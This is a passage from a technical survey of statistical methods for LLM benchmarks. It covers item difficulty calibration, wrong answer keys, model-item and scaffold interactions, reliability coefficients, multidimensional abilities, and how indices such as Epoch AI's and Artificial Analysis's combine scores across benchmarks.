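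Most calibrations use few models. Sun and colleagues had 12 for most of the 25 benchmarks in their study of difficulty gaps. In the one-parameter model, each calibration model adds $P(1-P)$ of information about an item's difficulty, where $P$ is its chance of passing the item. This is at most 0.25, so 12 models add at most 3, and the standard error of the difficulty is at least $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ units, even if the models' abilities are known exactly. The 95% interval is then about 1.1 units either way, so a model whose ability matches the estimated difficulty could have a true chance of passing anywhere from 24% to 76%. With 1,000 models, the standard error can be as low as 0.06. The larger errors from using 12 models mostly average out across a whole benchmark, but they can easily put a single item in the wrong difficulty level.

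Takayama and Shimizu point out that running the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its results but doesn't add an independent test-taker. In their simulations, the error in estimated item difficulty was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

A small pool of models can give better difficulty estimates on multiple-choice items if the probabilities that some models assign to each option are available, because the probability of the right answer carries more information than a pass or a fail. In a simulation, adding 50 models with such probabilities to 100 models with pass/fail results improved the difficulty estimates slightly more than adding 100 further pass/fail models. The simulation assumed that both kinds of result have the same average, which didn't quite hold in real data. For 22 models with both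 kinds of MMLU result, the pass/fail results tended to give higher ability estimates than the probabilities did.

Some items have no usable difficulty, no matter how many models take them. An item's difficulty is the ability level at which a model passes it half the time, and no such level exists if stronger models do no better than weaker ones. When Takayama and Shimizu fitted MMLU using results from more than 6,000 model entries, 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions got a slope of zero, meaning that the estimated chance of a correct answer did not rise with ability.

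#### Which models to put in the pool

The composition of the pool matters as well as its size. Zhang and colleagues reran EIP, their method of passing scores between models and items, on different subsets of their 30 models. After they removed 15 models at random, the new item difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. The correlation was 0.96 with only downloadable-weight models and 0.78 with only proprietary ones. High agreement is partly to be expected, because the full pool contains each subset compared with it. Comparing the downloadable-weight and proprietary pools directly would be a tougher test.

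Pools of models of a single size ranked items poorly. With only large models, 58% of the items were too easy to rank, and with only small or only medium models, more than 30% were impossible. With models of all sizes, fewer than 3% of the items were too easy or impossible. Agreement with the human majority was 90% for the mixed pool and between 39% and 64% for pools of one size. Part of the difference must come from ties, because two items can't be ranked if every model in the pool passes both. A mixed pool is therefore useful for covering a wide range of difficulty, but an evaluator who wants to separate the strongest current models gains little from including models that fail every item that could separate them.

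### Wrong answer keys that look like difficulty

A pass rate measures agreement with the answer key, and some keys are wrong. When the key is wrong, the benchmark marks correct answers as failures, so most strong models fail the item and it looks hard. Paquin and Jain checked this against an earlier review of MMLU, which covered 5,984 of their questions and found errors in 374, or 6%. The faulty questions had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the sound ones, a gap of nearly one standard deviation of all the difficulties.

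A faulty item does limited harm to raw accuracy because it counts as one item among many, but scores that reward hard items increase the harm. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, and 6 of the hard ones have wrong answer keys. A strong model answers every item correctly, so it is marked wrong only on those 6 and scores 94% overall and 70% on the hard items. A weaker model gets 76 easy items and 10 of the 14 sound hard ones right, and it matches 5 of the wrong keys because those answers were in its training data. It scores 91% overall but 75% on the hard items. If the benchmark gives each hard item more than four times the weight of an easy one, the weaker model also gets the higher overall score.

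EIP is especially vulnerable to faulty items because it gives the most credit for items that few models pass. The two-parameter model is partly protected because faulty items tend to get low slopes. Stratified reporting has no such protection, and Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath's hardest tier show that a large share of the items in a hard level can be faulty.

#### Telling a wrong key from a hard item

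In the response matrix, the pass rate on a hard but sound item rises with model ability, while the pass rate on an item with a wrong answer key often falls. This happens because better models more reliably avoid the wrong answer in the key. An ordinary two-parameter fit can represent the falling pass rate only through the item's difficulty or slope.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the four-parameter formula instead, in which $d$ is the highest chance of passing that any model can reach. They estimate the models' abilities first and then fit each item twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. If $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood of the results, the indicator is

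$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1).$$

A positive value means that the results fit better if very strong models never match the key.

They applied the test to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, using the results of 114 models. Of the 200 items with the highest values, 95% had wrong keys. The figure was 91.5% for the top 200 under a simpler rule, which ranks items by how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, and 72.5% for the top 200 ranked by low slope. Of all items with a positive value, 81% had a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 judged the items by weighing the opinions of several strong models. The method and the check therefore both rely on strong models being right, and both would treat a correct key as wrong if those models shared a mistake.

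Many of the errors came from how people built the benchmarks. Some answer keys reward an answer for following a formatting rule even though another answer is better, and others contain errors copied from older benchmarks. According to the key for one business etiquette item, women in Japan are expected to take the lead in meetings.

Wrong answer keys can also expose a model that has learned a benchmark's answers. Land and Bikel studied reward models, which grade other models' answers during training. On the items the method had flagged, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the test's questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark. The results can't show which explanation is correct.

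A marking rule can make items look harder than they are, even when the answer key is right. In the financial benchmark, strict text matching marked 99 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill's answers wrong on the three task types with open-ended answers. A second language model, acting as judge, accepted 93 of them. Difficulty estimates based on the strict results would partly reflect how hard the answers are to format.

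None of these patterns help when every model fails an item, because an impossible question and a wrong answer key then produce the same results. Tong and colleagues send such items to a strong reasoning model together with the key and a sample of the failed answers. The model corrects the key, confirms it, or marks the question as ambiguous or unusable, and human reviewers make the final decision.

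## Whether models agree on which items are hard

Difficulty-adjusted scores can mislead readers if the items that are hard for one model are easy for another, even when the evaluator has estimated difficulty precisely, with separate calibration models and correct answer keys. Giving extra credit for hard items, reporting results by difficulty level and subtracting a market's error all use a single difficulty number per item, so they assume that models largely agree on which items are harder. The one-parameter model builds in this assumption, because its item curves never cross.

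The first evidence that models agree on which tasks are hard is the size of the difficulty effect. In the agent results that Hardy and colleagues analyzed, the standard deviation in log-odds was 2.41 between tasks and 0.88 for the pairing of model and task. Squaring these gives variances of about 5.8 and 0.8, so two models' underlying log-odds of success should correlate at about 5.8/(5.8 + 0.8) ≈ 0.88 across the tasks of a benchmark. A task that is unusually hard for one model is therefore nearly always hard for the other.

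Benchmarks also tend to rank models alike, as they would if all their items drew on one ability. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that correlations are higher when the models span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

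The case against builds on that caveat. People mostly use benchmarks to compare models of similar strength, and for those comparisons the interaction has to be small relative to the gap between the models, not the differences between items. In the agent results it wasn't, because the standard deviation between models was only 0.78.

Two models with similar scores can pass quite different items. One such pair appears in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). On 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a version of Phi-3-mini passed 3,253 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B passed 3,239, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two models passed. Wang's rule of thumb for paired results predicts about 1,420 such items for two models with these scores, and two models with unrelated results would have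 about 2,830. The results of Phi and DeepSeek correlate at 0.24, about half the usual figure.

### Variance components and the reliability coefficient

Generalizability theory gives a way to decide between these views for a particular comparison. It uses the variances of the model effects ($\sigma_a^2$), the difficulty main effects ($\sigma_d^2$), the model-by-item interactions ($\sigma_g^2$) and chance ($\sigma_e^2$), which are called variance components.

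If every model takes the same $n$ items once, the variance of the models' average scores is $\sigma_a^2 + (\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2)/n$. To estimate $\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2$, the analyst removes the row and column averages from the response matrix and computes the variance that remains. Dividing this variance by $n$ and subtracting the result from the variance of the average scores gives an estimate of $\sigma_a^2$.

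The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from the models themselves. With $r$ runs of each item, it is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_g^2/n + \sigma_e^2/(nr)}.$$

The difficulty variance $\sigma_d^2$ does not appear in $R$ because a hard item lowers every model's score by the same amount. $R$ also equals the squared correlation between the observed scores and the scores that the models would get on average over all items of the same kind.

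Reliability depends on which models the evaluator compares. Suppose $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are both 0.05 and the benchmark has 100 items with one run each. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, $\sigma_a^2$ is 0.01 and $R$ is 0.91. If it is 2 points, $\sigma_a^2$ is 0.0004 and $R$ is 0.29.

A reliability $R$, such as 0.44 or 0.94, is easier to interpret as the chance that a benchmark puts two randomly chosen models in the right order. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, that chance is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\sqrt{R})/\pi$.

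| Reliability | Chance of ordering a random pair correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 63% |
| 0.44 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 83% |
| 0.84 | 87% |
| 0.94 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 97% |

### Agent benchmarks and the software around the model

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of its work and turns its output into actions. A scaffold may suit one model better than another, so Hardy and colleagues added this pairing to the formula. With $n$ tasks and $s$ scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

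$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_g^2/n + \sigma_h^2/s + \sigma_e^2/(ns)}.$$

The new component, $\sigma_h^2$, is the variance from pairings of model and scaffold, and $\sigma_e^2$ now covers the remaining variance, including chance. Adding tasks shrinks every term that contains $n$ but doesn't change $\sigma_h^2/s$.

The study uses 22 agent benchmarks. Nine of them, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, had enough tasks for separate estimates. The other 13, from a collection called the Harbor Index, appear only in a combined analysis, which supported the same broad pattern.

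On the nine benchmarks, the same results gave a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold) and between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. If a model does especially well in one scaffold, that advantage is signal for a company that will deploy the combination, but error for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

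This error limits how much adding tasks can improve a benchmark. Even with unlimited tasks of the same kind, the reliability of the model rankings would rise by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of browsing tasks on live websites, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. *Ask Which, Not How Good* finds the same kind of limit when AI judges mark the answers. If some judges favor some systems, only adding judges helps, not adding items.

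Scaffolds also change which tasks are hard. The interaction between task and scaffold had a standard deviation of 1.03 in log-odds, compared with 0.88 for that between task and model, and Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the scaffold interaction is larger. These figures imply that two models' log-odds should correlate across tasks at about 0.90 if they use the same scaffold, but at only about 0.76 if they use different ones. Difficulty estimates from one scaffold are therefore less reliable for another.

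Using several benchmarks and several scaffolds raises reliability much more than adding tasks does. In the joint analysis of the nine benchmarks, the variance was 0.61 between models, 0.27 for the pairing of model and benchmark, 0.13 for the pairing of model and scaffold, and 0.30 for the combination of all three. With these estimates, the version of the formula for several benchmarks gives the following reliabilities.

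| Benchmarks | Scaffolds | 100 tasks in total | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The study's own projections are close to this, at about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine benchmarks with the same number of tasks. A balanced selection of tasks that costs about $19,000 would be about as reliable as the full set, which costs more than $47,000.

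The scaffold estimates are rough because each benchmark has results from only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each. The researchers also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. They got 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.58, and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

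A common ability does seem to exist underneath these interactions. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimated model effects with rankings on four outside benchmarks. The Kendall correlation averaged 0.79, versus 0.46 for the models' plain average scores. Three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, and none of the differences was conclusive by itself.

Safety benchmarks may have less in common with one another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested a handful of models with four scaffolds on four safety benchmarks, and the pairing of model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variance. Three variants of the analysis gave reliabilities of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00, and all three intervals included zero. The study had too few models to settle whether a general safety ranking exists, but it gives no support for assuming one.

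### Science and mathematics items on MMLU

MMLU comes with its subjects already sorted into STEM (3,153 items in 19 subjects) and everything else (10,889 items in 38 subjects). Paquin and Jain estimated a separate ability for each group in each of their 1,000 models, and the two abilities correlated at 0.965.

The correlation is reliably below 1, and two abilities predicted held-back results better than one did. The improvement was only 243.6 units of log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the statistical model assigns to the observed results) over 703,696 results, or about 0.0003 per result. One ability is practically as good as two for predicting whether a model will pass an MMLU item.

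The difference is larger when choosing the best models. A user who picked the top 50 models by total score would miss 11 of the top 50 on STEM items, or 22%. This can happen despite a correlation of 0.965 because strong models are close together. The gap between a model's two abilities had a standard deviation of 0.19, with each ability measured in standard deviations. If ability is normally distributed, half of the top 50 out of 1,000 models lie within about 0.32 of the cutoff, so small gaps can move many models across it.

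The 22% figure is weak evidence of anything specific to STEM, though. A random set of 3,153 items would displace 14.4% of the models, because a smaller test gives a noisier ranking. A random choice of 19 whole subjects would displace 22.4%, slightly more than the STEM subjects did. Paquin and Jain therefore treat the figure as a drawback for users, not as separate evidence for two abilities. The STEM split matters most for a minority of models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability was 0.88 above its other ability. The two abilities nearly matched in 83.5% of models.

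### Mapping which models pass which items

Subject labels are only one guess about where models differ. Luo and colleagues instead estimated the interactions from the response matrix, using 1,348 models and the BIG-Bench Hard items. Their method places every model and every item on a two-dimensional map and extends the one-parameter model with the distance between them:

$$\ln\frac{P_{mi}}{1-P_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert.$$

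Here $\theta_m$ is the model's overall ability, $\beta_i$ is the item's easiness, and $z_m$ and $w_i$ are their positions on the map. A model does better on items near it on the map than its ability alone would predict. Items that lie close together suit the same models, so an evaluator can try to work out what the items in a cluster have in common.

Often the items in a cluster shared a correct answer. Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles, split into one cluster where the answer is "yes" and another where it is "no". BgGPT passed all 122 "yes" items and none of the 128 "no" items, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Each model scores about 50%, presumably by giving the same answer every time. No single difficulty number for an item fits both models, but their disagreement has nothing to do with skill at logic.

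Luo and colleagues then added a term for each model's tendency to do well on items with a particular correct answer. Phi and DeepSeek, the pair with nearly equal totals, had opposite tendencies. Removing these tendencies from the scores moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th, while the median model moved 61 places.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. In a separate test of 17 models on four benchmarks, the researchers compared two ways of scoring multiple-choice answers, one based on the option's letter and one on its full text. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 without adjustment, but at 0.88 after the researchers removed the answer tendencies from the letter-based scores. An evaluator who wants to remove the effect of an answer format may do better to change the format than to adjust the scores afterwards.

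In a group of 100 models, adding the map to a fit that already accounted for tasks and correct answers lowered the average negative log-likelihood per held-back result from 0.354 to 0.332. That reduction of 0.022 is roughly 60 times the reduction from the STEM split on MMLU. The benchmarks and starting points differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that subject labels miss most of the disagreement between models.

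### Items that favor a model family or a language

Exam boards have long checked for questions that favor one group of students over another group of the same overall ability. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. The usual check, the Mantel–Haenszel test, sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability and compares the two groups within each band. For one item, let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the numbers of models from one family in band $k$ that pass and fail, let $c_k$ and $d_k$ be the same numbers for another family, and let $T_k$ be the total. The combined odds ratio is

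$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k/T_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k/T_k}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the item favors neither family. If 15 of 20 Llama models and 5 of 10 Mixtral models pass an item in every band, the odds of passing are 3 to 1 for Llama and 1 to 1 for Mixtral, so $\alpha$ is 3.

Paquin and Jain ran this test on MMLU with the Llama family as the reference. The share of items with at least a moderate difference was 42.9% for Mixtral, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi, and it was about 7 percentage points higher among STEM items for all three. These large shares probably exaggerate the effect on total scores. The test compares models of equal overall ability, so items that favor one family must roughly balance items that favor the other across the whole exam. A subset of the items can still favor one family, which may be why nearly tied models from different families swapped ranks when researchers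 rebuilt benchmarks from other items.

Selection doesn't always create such an imbalance. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, used a panel of models from five families to help choose its items, and the same families appear on its leaderboard. *M-GATE* also rescored every model on items chosen without a given family's panel member. On a scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's models changed by −0.014 relative to the others and Google's by +0.022. Sampling noise for a single model was 0.03 to 0.04, so the choice of panel doesn't explain those families' positions.

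Translating a benchmark can change the order of its items by difficulty, even when the models stay the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) compared the difficulty of items in English and in other languages, after correcting for overall shifts between the scales. On average, 48% of the items in MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test, differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. On MMLU the average was 32%, and it reached 69% for Swahili. The average shift would change a 50% chance of passing by about 22 points. Errors in the estimates inflate that average because it ignores the direction of each shift, but the significant shifts were larger, at about 38 points. Evaluators therefore need to recalibrate difficulty levels from an English benchmark before using them for its translations.

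### Models with several abilities

If one ability can't describe the models, an evaluator can estimate several. In multidimensional item response theory, model $m$ has abilities $\theta_{m1}, \ldots, \theta_{mK}$, and item $i$ has a slope for each of them:

$$P_{mi} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{ik}\,\theta_{mk} - b_i\Big).$$

Suppose one item depends only on coding ability and another only on visual ability, each with a slope of 1 and $b_i = 1$. A model with a coding ability of 2 and a visual ability of 0 passes the coding item 73% of the time and the visual item 27% of the time. A model with these abilities swapped has the pass rates swapped. Averaged over the two models, the items are equally hard, but each model fails one much more often than the other.

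Allowing for several abilities matters most on safety benchmarks. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually group with safety benchmarks, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. Scores on WMDP, which gives credit for lacking dangerous knowledge, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning, so models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower.

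The two-ability fit correctly predicted 79% of held-back answers, compared with 70% for a simpler method that uses only each model's average score on the benchmark. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of a second ability, because the simpler method also ignores how hard each item is. The plain average did slightly better than the two-ability fit at ranking models by their results on randomly held-back items.

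Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found three abilities in eight safety benchmarks, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models score well on HarmBench by refusing harmful requests and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look suspicious, and scores on the two were negatively correlated. An item that is hard for a cautious model can be easy for a permissive one. Averaging the two benchmarks into a single safety score would cancel out much of what they measure. The 192 models in the study included 41 pairs with matching abilities, and the median pair still disagreed on 1,052 of the more than 5,000 items, so even three abilities leave many differences unexplained.

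Capability benchmarks look more alike. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. Differences between the benchmarks, mainly in difficulty, accounted for 43% of the variance in scores. Interactions between the benchmark and a model's architecture, contributor or type of tuning accounted for only 3% to 5% each. One general ability plus a smaller specific ability for each benchmark described the data best. Models tuned to follow instructions did better on the ability specific to the instruction-following test but worse on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories.

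The ranking by general ability correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. *AI Cartography* attributes this to noise in the leaderboard. Some of the difference could also come from real strengths on one or two benchmarks, which count toward an average but not toward a general ability.

#### The Epoch index with more than one ability

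Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further abilities in the data behind the company's index. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variance. The largest component gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half of the variance. Only one other component stood out from random noise, and it was borderline. It had positive weights on agent benchmarks such as OSWorld, which tests computer use, and negative weights on visual tests such as VideoMME and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Claude. The analysis filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have hidden some specialization.

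These results match the earlier finding that Claude models scored above the index's prediction on a coding benchmark and below it on a visual one. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared separate indices for each field with the general index. Claude models of most generations scored above their general index on software engineering and below it on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

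Epoch AI considers two explanations for why one component dominates. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Current benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But if the abilities are unrelated, models will agree on which items are hard only as long as developers keep improving all of those abilities together. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second explanation.

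Fitting several abilities to benchmark averages is difficult. An extension of the index to four abilities also includes groups of people. Most of them do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks and older question-answering tests, and they predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability did. But only 6% of the table of scores was filled in, and repeated fits found different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently.

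### When one difficulty scale is enough

A single ability scale is adequate for predicting pass rates, and for ranking models that are far apart in ability and took similar items under the same conditions. On MMLU, adding a second ability barely improved predictions. A single scale is also better when there are too few results to estimate a second ability well, since a poorly estimated one can change the ranking arbitrarily.

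A difficulty-adjusted score misleads when evaluators use it to separate models of similar strength and then generalize beyond the test. In the agent estimates, for one benchmark with one scaffold, the interactions that more tasks can't remove add an error with a standard deviation of about 1.2 log-odds to the gap between two models. The gap must be about 2.3 log-odds to rule out this error at the 95% level. If one model passes half the tasks, the other would have to pass about 91% to support a claim about agent tasks in general. A much smaller lead can show that one system is better on that benchmark.

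A single difficulty scale also fails when some items reward the opposite behavior from others, as in refusal tests, or when the evaluator applies existing difficulty estimates to a new language, scaffold or answer format. An evaluator can check for these problems by estimating difficulties from two groups of models or under two sets of conditions. If the two sets of estimates differ by more than sampling error explains, the evaluator should report results separately for the groups of items on which they differ.

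## What each method gives up when models are compared across benchmarks

An evaluator who combines several benchmarks into one score has to decide how much a point on an easy benchmark should count relative to a point on a hard one.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 96% | 20% |
| Model Q | 90% | 30% |
| Model R | 60% | 10% |

R is last on both. P and Q each lead on one, and their order depends on the rule for combining the scores.

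| Rule | P | Q | R | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 58% | 60% | 35% | Q |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.90 | P |
| Pairwise win rate | 75% | 75% | 0% | P and Q tie |
| Mean z-score | 0.44 | 0.87 | −1.31 | Q |

### Why the four rules disagree

The plain mean counts every percentage point the same. Q is 10 points ahead on the hard benchmark and 6 behind on the easy one, so it leads by 2 on average. Equal weights imply a target mix of half easy and half hard. If the easy benchmark had more than 62.5% of the weight, P would lead.

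Averaging log-odds gives more weight to gains near 0% and 100%. P fails 4% of the easy items and Q fails 10%, so P's odds of passing are 24 to 1 and Q's are 9 to 1, a gap of 0.98 in log-odds. On the hard benchmark, Q's odds are 3 to 7 and P's are 1 to 4, a gap of 0.54 in Q's favor. P therefore ranks first, and would do so whenever the easy benchmark had more than about 35% of the weight.

The one-parameter model also works in log-odds, but it would put Q first. With complete data, it ranks by the number of passes, and if each benchmark has 100 items, Q passes 120 and P passes 116. The two methods differ in how they treat noise. The log-odds of P's 96% have a standard error of about 0.51, twice the 0.25 for its 20%. A plain average of log-odds gives both the same weight, while the one-parameter fit gives less weight to the noisier one.

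A model's pairwise win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins across all benchmarks. P beats Q and R on the easy benchmark and R on the hard one, so it wins three of its four comparisons. Q also wins three. The win rate doesn't reflect the size of each win, so P and Q would still tie if P led the easy benchmark by only a tenth of a point.

A z-score measures how far a model is from the average of all the models, in standard deviations:

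$$z_{mb} = \frac{x_{mb} - \bar{x}_b}{s_b}.$$

Here $x_{mb}$ is model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$, and $\bar{x}_b$ and $s_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' scores on it. The standard deviation is 15.7 points on the easy benchmark, mostly because R is so far behind, and 8.2 on the hard one. P's 6-point lead on the easy benchmark is therefore 0.38 standard deviations, and Q's 10-point lead on the hard one is 1.22. If R is removed, P and Q tie, because with only two models each is always one standard deviation from the mean. One gets +1 and the other −1 on every benchmark, however large the gap.

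More data won't settle the disagreement. With 100 items per benchmark and no pairing, Q's 2-point lead has a standard error of about 3.5 points and P's 0.22 lead in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.35, so neither lead is statistically significant. With 1,200 items per benchmark, both would be significant, with Q ahead on one measure and P ahead on the other.

### Dependence on the other models in the pool

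Under win rates or z-scores, a third model's results can change the order of two others. Suppose R had scored 90% on the easy benchmark and 5% on the hard one. The easy benchmark's standard deviation would fall to 2.8 points and the hard one's would rise to 10.3. P's average z-score would be 0.79 and Q's 0.21, so P would lead, even though neither P's nor Q's results had changed.

Win rates can break a tie in the same way. If a fourth model scores 93% on the easy benchmark and 15% on the hard one, it beats Q on the easy one and loses to P on both. P now wins five of its six comparisons, and Q wins four.

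The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule that uses only rankings has to give something up when there are three or more options. If the rule ranks one model above another whenever every benchmark does, and if its order for two models depends only on how those two rank against each other on each benchmark, then it must always copy the ranking of one particular benchmark. The plain mean and the mean of log-odds avoid this limit because they use the sizes of the gaps between scores. Both compare P and Q using only those two models' scores.

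Ability scales with slopes are somewhere in between. In a two-parameter fit to 100 items per benchmark, P ranks first if the easy items' slope is more than 1.67 times the hard items' slope. Other models' results help determine the slopes, so they can also affect whether P or Q ranks first.

On a public leaderboard, the pool can also be full of near-duplicates. Hardy and colleagues point out in *AI Cartography* that many of the submissions they analyzed are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating these as independent makes results look too precise and skews them toward the most common families. Who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than its architecture or its type of tuning. Duplicates also change z-scores. If the leaderboard had 50 copies of R instead of one, Q's lead over P would grow from 0.42 standard deviations to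 1.17.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

The mean of log-odds is most sensitive to scores near 0% or 100%, where benchmarks measure ability worst. Suppose the easy benchmark has 50 items, so that P's 96% is 48 passes. One more failure would lower P's average from 0.90 to 0.68, almost level with Q, and a second would put Q ahead.

At the other end of the scale, a rise from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 in log-odds. On a 100-item benchmark, that rise is one extra pass, and it counts for more than Q's 10-point lead on the hard benchmark.

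A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to substitute a score below 100%. If P passed every easy item, its average would be 2.76 with a recorded score of 99.9% and 1.60 with 99%, and nothing in the data favors either choice. Wrong answer keys add to the problem, because a model may make the last gains before 100% only by matching the errors.

Percentages have the opposite weakness, because ceiling effects shrink the gaps between strong models in a plain mean.

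Epoch AI requires informative scores for its single-field indices, such as mathematics, as well as for its general index. To be included in a single-field index, a model must have normalized scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

### Benchmarks that count twice

Suppose the creators of the easy benchmark publish it as two halves, and every model scores the same on each half as it did on the whole. No model's answers have changed, but P has now overtaken Q on the plain mean of the three benchmarks, 70.7% to 70%. P also has the higher pairwise win rate, 83% to 67%.

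Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the method behind the Epoch index. Because they use average scores instead of item-level results, splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight. The split would not affect a fit to individual items.

Few people split benchmarks on purpose, but many build similar ones. Five coding benchmarks that all reward the same habits with the same tools are partly five copies of one measurement. If a model's departures from its general level correlate at $\rho$ between any two of $n$ benchmarks, their average is only as precise as that of

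$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent benchmarks. Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7. A statistical method that treats them as ten independent measurements will give them too much influence and make the error bars about half as wide as they should be.

Grouping benchmarks into categories with fixed weights limits how much extra benchmarks of one kind can skew the overall score. An extra coding benchmark then takes weight from the other coding benchmarks, and the total weight for coding stays the same. This works less well if the categories are poorly drawn, because similar benchmarks can end up in different ones.

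### Scores that developers leave out

A weak model can rank higher when some of its scores are missing. If R's developer publishes only the result on the easy benchmark, R's average over its published scores is 60%, which ties it with Q and puts it ahead of P.

An ability scale corrects this part of the problem. It compares R's 60% with the 96% and 90% that P and Q got on the same benchmark, so R stays last. It can't correct for a developer who chooses to publish the benchmarks on which the model did unusually well for its ability. Epoch AI's formula treats differences from the predicted scores as random, but selective publication makes them systematically positive.

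On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and noise of 0.1, which are plausible values on Epoch AI's scale, a score near 50% gives an estimate of a model's capability with a standard error of $0.1/(0.08 \times 0.25) = 5$ points. If a developer runs ten such benchmarks and publishes the five most flattering scores, the combined estimate will be too high by 0.74 of these standard errors on average, or roughly 3.7 points. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on that scale.

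Epoch AI accepts that developers' reports may be cherry-picked. To reduce this bias, it adds results from its own evaluations and from independently run leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model does well. The bias shrinks as more of a model's scores come from these sources, but new models often have few such scores.

Developers can also tune a model to the benchmarks, and no method of combining scores can detect that from the scores alone. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, its index understates the gap between open-weight and closed models.

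### How current indices combine benchmarks

Two of the best-known indices combine benchmark results in nearly opposite ways. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, averages a small set of evaluations with fixed weights, while Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to a large, incomplete table of scores.

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories.

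| Category | Evaluations and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The company runs the evaluations itself under the same conditions for every model, which rules out selective reporting by developers. This also lets the index, like a paired comparison, rank models without adjusting for difficulty.

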